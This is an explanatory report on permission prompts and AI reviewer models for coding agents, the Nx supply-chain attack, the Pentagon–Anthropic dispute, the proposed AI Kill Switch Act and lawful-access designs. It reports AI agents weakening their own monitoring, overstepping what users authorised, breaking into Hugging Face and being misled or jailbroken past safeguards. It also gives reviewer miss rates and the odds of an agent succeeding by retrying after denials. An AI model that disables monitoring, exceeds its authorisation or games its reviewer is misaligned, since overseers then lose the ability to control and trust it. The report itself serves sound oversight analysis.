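People who see the same question many times a day stop reading it. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. They do refuse some requests, and rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips the approval prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

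*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) described similar habits among OpenAI staff. A sizable minority had let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another Codex with no checks.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals protecting their own code may do better. Still, the decline is good evidence of fatigue.

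### The Nx compromise

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software that programmers install about six million times a week. The attackers had stolen a credential that let them release packages under the project's name, according to the Nx team's account, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025). The malicious versions were available for four hours. They searched each computer for passwords and other secrets, then uploaded what they found to public pages on GitHub. They also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help with the search, using settings that skip permission checks.

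*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. The attackers then used stolen GitHub credentials to make public over 6,700 private code repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of them organisations. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub credentials still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the first pages. GitHub then cancelled most of the credentials, leaving about 5% valid.

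The AI tools added little to the damage. About half the victims had one installed, and the AI search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. In a sample of 20,000 files taken through the AI search, Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the leak as a whole. Ordinary code had collected most of the rest.

Other safeguards kept working with permission prompts turned off. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the working folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Some Claude Code runs failed because the user first had to approve the setting that skips the prompts. These were 2025 tools, and an attacker would probably get more out of today's agents.

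The Nx team worked with npm, which distributes the packages, to remove the malicious versions and cancel the stolen credential. The team stopped using stored credentials for publishing, and a person now has to approve every release with a second login step. Strumpflohner thought the team's critical mistake was letting anyone who got into its code repository also publish. Human approval works better for releases than for a coding agent's actions, because someone asked once per release has more reason to read the request than someone asked a hundred times a day.

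### How authority passes from person to agent

A permission setting is meant to record the user's choice. On the computers that installed the malicious Nx packages, a program made that choice with the user's rights, and the AI tools could not reliably tell the difference. Agents can also misread instructions as granting authority. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both cases, software used a person's authority for something that person had not approved.

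Permission overrides are harder to control when one agent delegates to another. A subagent gets its task from the first agent instead of the user. Anthropic found that such a task looks fully authorised to the subagent even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic's software therefore checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, because it can still compare them with the user's request at that point.

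### A second model as reviewer

OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer an option between constant permission prompts and none, in which a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on individual and team plans in August and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan.

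Auto mode works as follows:

1. Claude Code allows low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, without a review.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before making the final decision.
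4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

As Anthropic first described it, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a command it would otherwise block. It also does not read the files and web pages the agent has read. This protects it from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in that material.

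Codex uses its reviewer only when the agent asks to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer usually receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. This gives it more context than Anthropic's reviewer has, but also exposes it to text an attacker may have written. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user about the other three, rather than asking about all 720.

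A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse. This override is far narrower than Full Access, which removes the check from that action and every later one.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can err by blocking a harmless action or by missing a dangerous one. Reviewers rarely block harmless actions. Auto mode stopped 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, and Auto-review denied about 0.9% of a sample of actions that OpenAI's users had approved.

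The rate of missed dangers varies much more. The highest rates come from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), which tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on recorded actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

| Source of the figures | Reviewer | Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
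| Anthropic | Auto mode | 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | 17% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Auto mode | The commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Artificial cases of overstepping | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
| *Explicit authorization scope* | Claude Code | 24 recorded actions | 67% |
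| *Explicit authorization scope* | Codex | 84 recorded actions | 92% |
| *Explicit authorization scope* | Qwen Code | 35 recorded actions | 80% |

The tests used different actions, so their results are not directly comparable. Some samples are also small. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The gap most likely exists because it is easier to recognise a dangerous command than to determine whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. When the independent researchers told the reviewers explicitly what the user had authorised, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for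 Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. Wrongful blocks fell too. Using a stronger model from the same company did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code, although Trębacz and colleagues had found in their own tests that more powerful models judged users' intentions better.

OpenAI's reviewer has also failed in real use. The company already required Auto-review for all internal Codex work when its agents weakened their own monitoring, and it has since specifically instructed the reviewer to block this, according to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026).

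### Why an imperfect reviewer can be safer than a switch

Anthropic accepts that a user who carefully reads every prompt may be safer without auto mode. But few users seem to do this, and a fair comparison has to include those who turn the prompts off. Let q be the share of sessions with prompts off, and h the share of dangerous actions that users catch when prompts are on. If such actions are equally common in both kinds of session, the share that gets through is

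M = q + (1 − q)(1 − h)

With Anthropic's figures of 25% for q and 13.6% for h, M is about 90%. Even if users caught every dangerous action they were asked about, M would be 25%, which is worse than the 17% that auto mode missed among real cases of overstepping. The estimate is rough, partly because some people use bypass mode only on isolated machines where little can go wrong. If the miss rates in the independent test are typical, a reviewer may be no better than tired users, though it would still stop some actions that bypass mode lets through.

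A stricter reviewer can be less safe overall if it interrupts users so often that they turn it off. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, used alone, missed only 6.6% of the real cases but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, about 21 times as many as the full system. If the extra interruptions drove a share s of users to bypass mode, where nothing is caught, the overall miss rate would be 0.066 + 0.934s. This exceeds the full system's 17% miss rate once s is above about 11%. Anthropic therefore has a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to tolerate some misses.

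Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned, Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attacks worked on Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% worked in bypass mode, so nearly all of the protection came from the models' own resistance.

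An automatic reviewer also has weaknesses that a crowd of human reviewers does not. A trick that deceives one copy may work on every user's copy, and OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. An agent can also try again after a denial. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20, which is why both companies stop an agent after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is no defence against a model that hides its intentions, since the model may do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

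Bypass mode and Full Access remain available. A reviewer protects people who would otherwise have turned off the prompts, but malicious code running with a user's rights, like that in the Nx packages, can try to start the agent without a reviewer. An employer could prevent this by removing both modes from its staff's machines, although the code could still steal files without an agent.

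## Government demands: the Pentagon dispute and the AI Kill Switch Act

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without two limits that the company insisted on, and members of Congress proposed letting the government shut down private companies' AI systems in an emergency.

### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic set looser terms for the department than for its commercial customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal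 autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

The department worked under these terms for more than a year. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

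Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He defended the weapons ban on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Better models could eventually overcome the objection about weapons, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance.

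On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

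The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### A contractual limit and a technical one

Anthropic's two bans were promises by the customer, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to compile files on a million Americans, the request would have violated the contract, but no classifier would have blocked it. A monitoring program would have given the request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see that score. The model might have refused because of its training. If it had complied, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak, and could then have ended the contract or sued.

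A technical limit works even if the customer breaks its promises. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. In her order, Judge Rita Lin found nothing to suggest that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. Still, a government body could not do some of its work until a company changed a setting, and the Pentagon did not want to be in that position during a war.

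Anthropic (2026) told a federal appeals court in its brief that once the Pentagon has deployed Claude on a classified network, the company has no access to the model, cannot see how anyone uses it and has no technical means to disable or alter it. Lin found the evidence for this unrebutted. A deployed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using.

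Anthropic can cancel a commercial account in minutes, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using a copy of its model on a classified network for something the contract prohibited. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", only the law and the model's training would have limited how the Pentagon used the model.

Even without a kill switch, Anthropic still has influence because it decides how to train the next version, and a military that wants current AI has to keep accepting new versions. Testing gives the department some protection, but no set of tests can establish how a model will respond to every input.

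### What each side feared

Michael set out the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or back doors. He also complained that Anthropic insisted on terms that permitted less than the law does, had turned hostile in the press and wanted a role in approving operations.

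As evidence for the approval role, Michael cited a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that it raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection to that use.

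Lin wrote that during the lawsuit the government had backed away from its claim about back doors and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. But part of the Pentagon's argument doesn't depend on a back door. Commanders who plan around a tool need to know they can use it, and in a democracy the elected government, not a supplier, decides what the armed forces may lawfully do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Hegseth told Amodei that the department had other suppliers, which would never hold a veto over it.

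Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another supplier but objected to being labelled a national security threat for negotiating in the open. It argued that a real saboteur would have signed the department's terms without complaint and then secretly subverted its systems. Anthropic also pointed out that Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security and that, after calling the company a risk, he kept its models in use for up to six months. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos.

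These facts are strong evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage, but weaker evidence that they did not fear dependence. A customer can need a supplier today and still want to leave before the supplier's conditions become a problem, and a six-month phase-out is consistent with that.

Each side worried about the other having an override. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic could stop a system the military relied on, while Anthropic feared giving an unlimited exemption to a customer whose use it could neither see nor cut off. Anthropic had the better case on the technical facts, because nobody showed that it could interfere with a deployed model. Those facts don't settle the political question of who should set limits on military AI.

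### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in a district court in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, based on a 2010 defence law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary sabotages or otherwise subverts a national security system | Any person sabotages or otherwise manipulates a product, for example to deny its function |
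| Early ruling | March 26: Lin sided with Anthropic | April 8: the court refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Lin struck down the designation | September 25: the court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The appeals court heard arguments on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three judges doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Gregory Katsas said of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every other large language model the department might buy. The third judge, Karen Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

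In September, a majority of Katsas and Rao held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the missing kill switch, they noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". They also decided that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its public views on AI safety. Lin had concluded the opposite a month earlier, finding that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law, but held that it did not control the case.

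Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was meant for deliberate and deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. If the majority's reading stands, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has a strong reason to grant any exemption the Pentagon requests, because refusing would hurt the developer much more than losing one contract.

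Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicts that the court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

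The designation under the 2018 law remains in force for now. Without waiting for the courts, the department was preparing in September to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), published by Lieu's office, the sponsors say that no law requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way of stopping them, and that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. They want clear legal authority,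 responses that match the severity of the incident, and preserved records so that investigators can learn from failures. One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to the brakes that let a car go fast.

The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut such systems down, but that result doesn't show whom those voters would trust to use it.

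The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers other people access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions, including the thresholds, within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

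Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of these:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
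- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or by changing safety restrictions without permission.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

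An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as it can. It preserves the model's weights and records, tells users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
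4. CISA checks this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Breaking the law's ordinary rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and breaking the emergency rules up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that earned $500 million from its model would lose all of it in 25 days.

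Only one of the four kinds of incident requires harm, so the bill would probably have covered what happened in October 2026, when OpenAI's coding agents weakened their own monitoring without causing known damage. But the Secretary could give an order only after an incident had occurred, which makes the power narrower than its supporters suggest. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

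The bill might not have covered either incident its sponsors cite. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and one of the models involved was unreleased, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The Secretary could argue that the attack was no longer testing once the agents had left the controlled environment, but OpenAI would have a reasonable case against an order. The June shutdown followed a jailbreak. The model had not pursued a goal of its own, and nobody reported deaths or large losses, so the government might still have needed the export law.

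The bill does not exempt models that the military runs. Read literally, it could require Anthropic to be able to shut Claude down on classified networks. The Pentagon feared this ability, and Anthropic told the court it does not have it. Homeland Security could perhaps resolve this when it writes the detailed rules.

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't, he would have to introduce it again. His party takes control of the House that month, and its members have elected him to their fourth-highest post, so the proposal is likely to come up again.

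### Whether the bill repeats Clipper's mistakes

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a kill switch is a back door, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and defenders must protect. It offers Clipper as the clearest example, saying that researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. But the flaw Blaze found only helped users escape wiretaps, so the closest equivalent would be a rogue model that evaded its own shutdown.

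The comparison with Clipper is also weak because the two mechanisms work differently. Clipper needed new hardware and left copies of the keys with government agencies. The developer of a hosted model can already turn it off. Under the bill, the government would give an order and the company would carry it out, so no agency would hold a key. The mandate therefore creates less new risk than Clipper did, but it still creates some, because a control that can stop everything at once would be useful to a blackmailer or a hostile state. The risk would grow if Homeland Security's rules required a direct connection to the company's systems.

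CyberScoop's article notes that its analogy is limited because Clipper threatened confidentiality, whereas a kill switch threatens availability. If someone wrongly unlocks an encrypted message, its contents stay exposed, and the victim may never find out. Users would notice a wrongful shutdown of a model almost immediately, and the company could turn it back on. But the damage would start at once and reach everyone who depends on the model, which could include hospitals, banks and power companies.

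The cost of false shutdowns can be set against the benefit of the switch. Let p be the chance in a given year that it prevents a disaster costing L. Let f be the expected number of false shutdowns a year, T the hours each one lasts and c the cost per hour. The switch is worth having if

p × L > f × T × c

As an invented example, suppose a false shutdown happens once in ten years, lasts 24 hours and costs $50 million an hour. The average cost is $120 million a year, so if the disaster would cost $100 billion, the switch pays for itself once p exceeds 0.12%. As more services come to depend on one model, c rises and the case for a full shutdown weakens, unless customers have a fallback. The bill mentions moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of a model only as a measure for the Secretary to consider when writing the rules.

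Narrower stops would also cause less disruption. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that blocks the credentials agents need. It can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account.

CyberScoop's article is more persuasive when it argues that foreign customers may not want American AI if Washington can switch it off. The June order gave them good reason to worry, since it cut off foreign nationals everywhere. But that order was issued without the Kill Switch Act, so rejecting the bill would not remove the danger. Passing the bill might encourage other governments to demand the same power over models their citizens use, as cryptographers predicted would happen with access to encrypted messages.

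The article also calls revenue and computing power poor measures of danger. That is partly right, because a company earning $400 million from an equally capable model would be exempt. But simple thresholds let companies know in advance whether the law covers them. The article recommends mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. These could make an emergency less likely, but they would not help stop one that had already begun.

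### Switches in AI chips

A related dispute concerns the chips that run AI models. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. Under a similar proposal, which Slashdot summarised that year, each chip would hold a signed digital certificate. The chipmaker would administer the certificate, and a regulator would renew it periodically. If it expired, the chip would slow down or stop. The proposal itself warned that criminals might exploit the mechanism if it were built badly.

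As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act required a way to verify a chip's location, to catch smuggling, but not a way to turn the chip off. According to CyberScoop's article, the act, which may become part of this year's defence bill, would mandate a kill switch in chips. Location checks and kill switches are easy to confuse because a chip that reports its location could later be sent a command to stop if it is in the wrong country.

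Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes any such switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a switch built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that owners could not control and hackers would try to exploit. He too cited Clipper. He distinguished built-in switches from features that owners choose and control, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign buyers may avoid chips that another country can disable.

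The Clipper analogy fits chip switches much better than it fits controls on hosted models. A chip switch would sit in equipment that other people own, one licensing key could control many machines, and a flaw in the hardware might be impossible to repair. In the PKfail case, manufacturers were slow to replace even a leaked firmware key. The argument for chip switches is that they might stop models that no other control can reach. For example, someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run them.

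### A legal order and a 35-second stop

In June 2026 the government stopped two models without a kill switch law. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell which users they were, so it suspended both models for everyone.

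The government had the power to stop the models and Anthropic had the means, but neither had a way to block only the users the order covered. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but not to know each user's nationality, so a similar order could have the same result.

Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises law professor Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order exposed a gap in the law, because the government has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security asset but no coherent rules about when or by what standard to use that power. The Kill Switch Act would supply some rules. But it would not repeal the export law, so an official who found the new procedure inconvenient could still use the export law instead.

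OpenAI described a much faster stop in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says a central system can halt the model output of a computing job, such as a training run or a test, within 35 seconds of an order. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, roughly one action every 12 seconds, agents could take about three more actions in that time.

But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In the Hugging Face case, a faster switch would barely have shortened the 23 days between the June alert and the shutdown, because staff had decided that the run did not need to stop. The Kill Switch Act could add delay if a company waited for an official order, since the Secretary would first have to learn of the incident, which the company would have up to 15 days to report, and consult two other officials. Federal power is therefore more useful against a company that refuses to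 act than against an attack that lasts a weekend.

OpenAI's system also covers only what runs under its control. It could not recall an exploit that an agent had already sent elsewhere, or stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

### Who decides

In the *Lawfare* article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) write that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

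The AI Kill Switch Act would let a single cabinet secretary issue an order after consulting two other officials, who could not veto it, and without a judge's prior approval. The Secretary could choose anything from suspending one account to a complete shutdown, as long as the action was proportionate, a term the bill does not define. The grounds are also broad. Almost any agent that ignores an instruction could be said to be pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, so much would depend on the Secretary's restraint.

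In the Pentagon dispute, officials used a national security power against a company after a public argument with it. One court found that they were retaliating, and another found that the company's refusal to sign was reason enough. An official with a grievance could try to use a shutdown order in the same way, although the Secretary would first have to identify a covered incident. Even the threat of an order might make a company give way in another negotiation.

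The argument for letting one official decide is that it is faster. If software is already attacking hospitals, a judge who needs two days to understand the evidence is little help, and a company may play down an incident to protect its revenue. The bill lets the official act first and allows an appeal afterwards.

That appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, which also heard the Pentagon case. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military decisions during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. If a company appealed a shutdown, the court might defer similarly to the government. The company's customers would have even less protection, because the bill gives them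 no right to appeal. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken one could last until the Secretary withdrew it or the court struck it down.

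## Can a bypass be designed to be safe?

Engineers have to build a bypass that only people with the legal right to use it can use. Since 2018, cryptographers and intelligence officials have published several attempts to do this for encrypted data. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) reviewed them and found that researchers with a range of views agree that none is ready for billions of smartphone owners. AI developers can learn from these designs, because each lowers a particular risk and shows whom the public would still have to trust.

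### Savage's waiting period

The computer scientist Stefan Savage wanted police to be able to open a seized phone without being able to search phones in bulk. In his design, *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), each phone keeps a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that the phone can write to but not normally read. An unlock would work like this:

1. Police seize the phone and hold it for a set period, during which the mechanism does not respond.
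2. The manufacturer checks their legal authority and supplies an authorisation for that one phone.
3. The phone releases the passcode. It also shows a notice when it starts up, so the owner can learn of the attempt.

The passcodes stay on the phones, so there is no central database of them to steal. Someone who stole the manufacturer's keys would still need to get hold of each phone. The waiting period makes it harder to unlock a phone secretly while its owner is in the next room. However, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, give the period as three days and doubt that it would deter a dedicated attacker.

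The public would still have to trust the manufacturer. Savage argued that phone makers already guard the keys they use to sign software updates, which are about as dangerous as keys for unlocking phones. According to Monteiro, the cryptographer Matthew Green replied that makers need the signing keys only when they issue an update, perhaps once a month. Police would request unlocks every day, so more staff would have to handle the unlocking keys. Savage suggested requiring several people to approve each use. Mayank Varia, another cryptographer, suggested handling unlocks on the same schedule as updates. That would answer much of Green's objection, but police might then wait weeks for a phone to be unlocked.

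A similar design by Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, had a flaw that could have let a criminal trick police into unlocking someone else's phone. Savage outlined possible fixes but did not work them into a complete design.

### Wright and Varia's crumple zones

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In 2018 Charles Wright and Varia proposed encryption that gives way in a controlled manner too, so that anyone can break it by spending enough on computing. The spender first has to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle that costs between $100 million and several billion dollars, according to Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018). Each message then has its own puzzle, which costs between $1,000 and $1 million. If E is the entry cost and m the cost per message, reading n messages costs

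E + n × m

At an entry cost of $500 million plus $10,000 per message, a government would pay $510 million to read a thousand messages and $10.5 billion to read a million. Varia recommended changing the gatekeeper puzzle every year or two, which would make the government pay the entry cost again. Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* applies the same idea to records of network traffic, so that a company could make bulk searches of its own records expensive.

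Nobody holds a key in this design, so nobody can steal or misuse one. The cost also discourages mass surveillance. But solving the puzzles doesn't require a warrant, and a hostile state may be able to pay as easily as a friendly one. Everyone would have to trust that only legitimate governments will spend the money, and that the cost estimates will stay accurate for as long as the messages matter. If the price of computing halved every two years, a recorded message that cost $1,000 to read today would cost about $31 to read in ten years.

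### GCHQ's principles and the silent participant

The British officials whose 2018 essay answered two common objections to exceptional access also proposed rules for it. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, set out six principles:

- Governments seek access only when they have a legitimate need, legal authorisation and no less intrusive method.
- Investigators keep up with changes in technology.
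- They accept that they will not get access every time.
- No government gets unfettered access, and a real person at the company helps to carry out every request.
- Access does not fundamentally change how far users have to trust the company.
- The system is transparent, with some form of public audit.

Levy and Robinson called a global key under government control "catastrophically dumb". They suggested instead that a messaging company could add police to a suspect's chat. The messages would stay encrypted, but police would be one of the recipients, and the app would hide the usual notice that someone had joined. This avoids creating a store of keys that could open old messages, and because a person must act on each request, police can join only a limited number of chats.

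The reply came in May 2019 in *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal*, which Franklin and Thompson (2019) helped to coordinate. Its 47 signatories, including 23 civil society organisations, supported all six principles but argued that the silent participant would break the ones on trust and transparency. Users rely on a messaging company to give them the correct key for each contact. If the company could secretly add another key, users would no longer know who was reading their messages.

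Levy and Robinson had stressed that the notice would be hidden only from the target and possibly the people the target was talking to. The signatories answered that the company would have to rewrite software that every user runs, so a mistake could expose everyone. Both statements can be true, because the app would hide the notice on only a few phones, but the code for hiding it would be on all of them.

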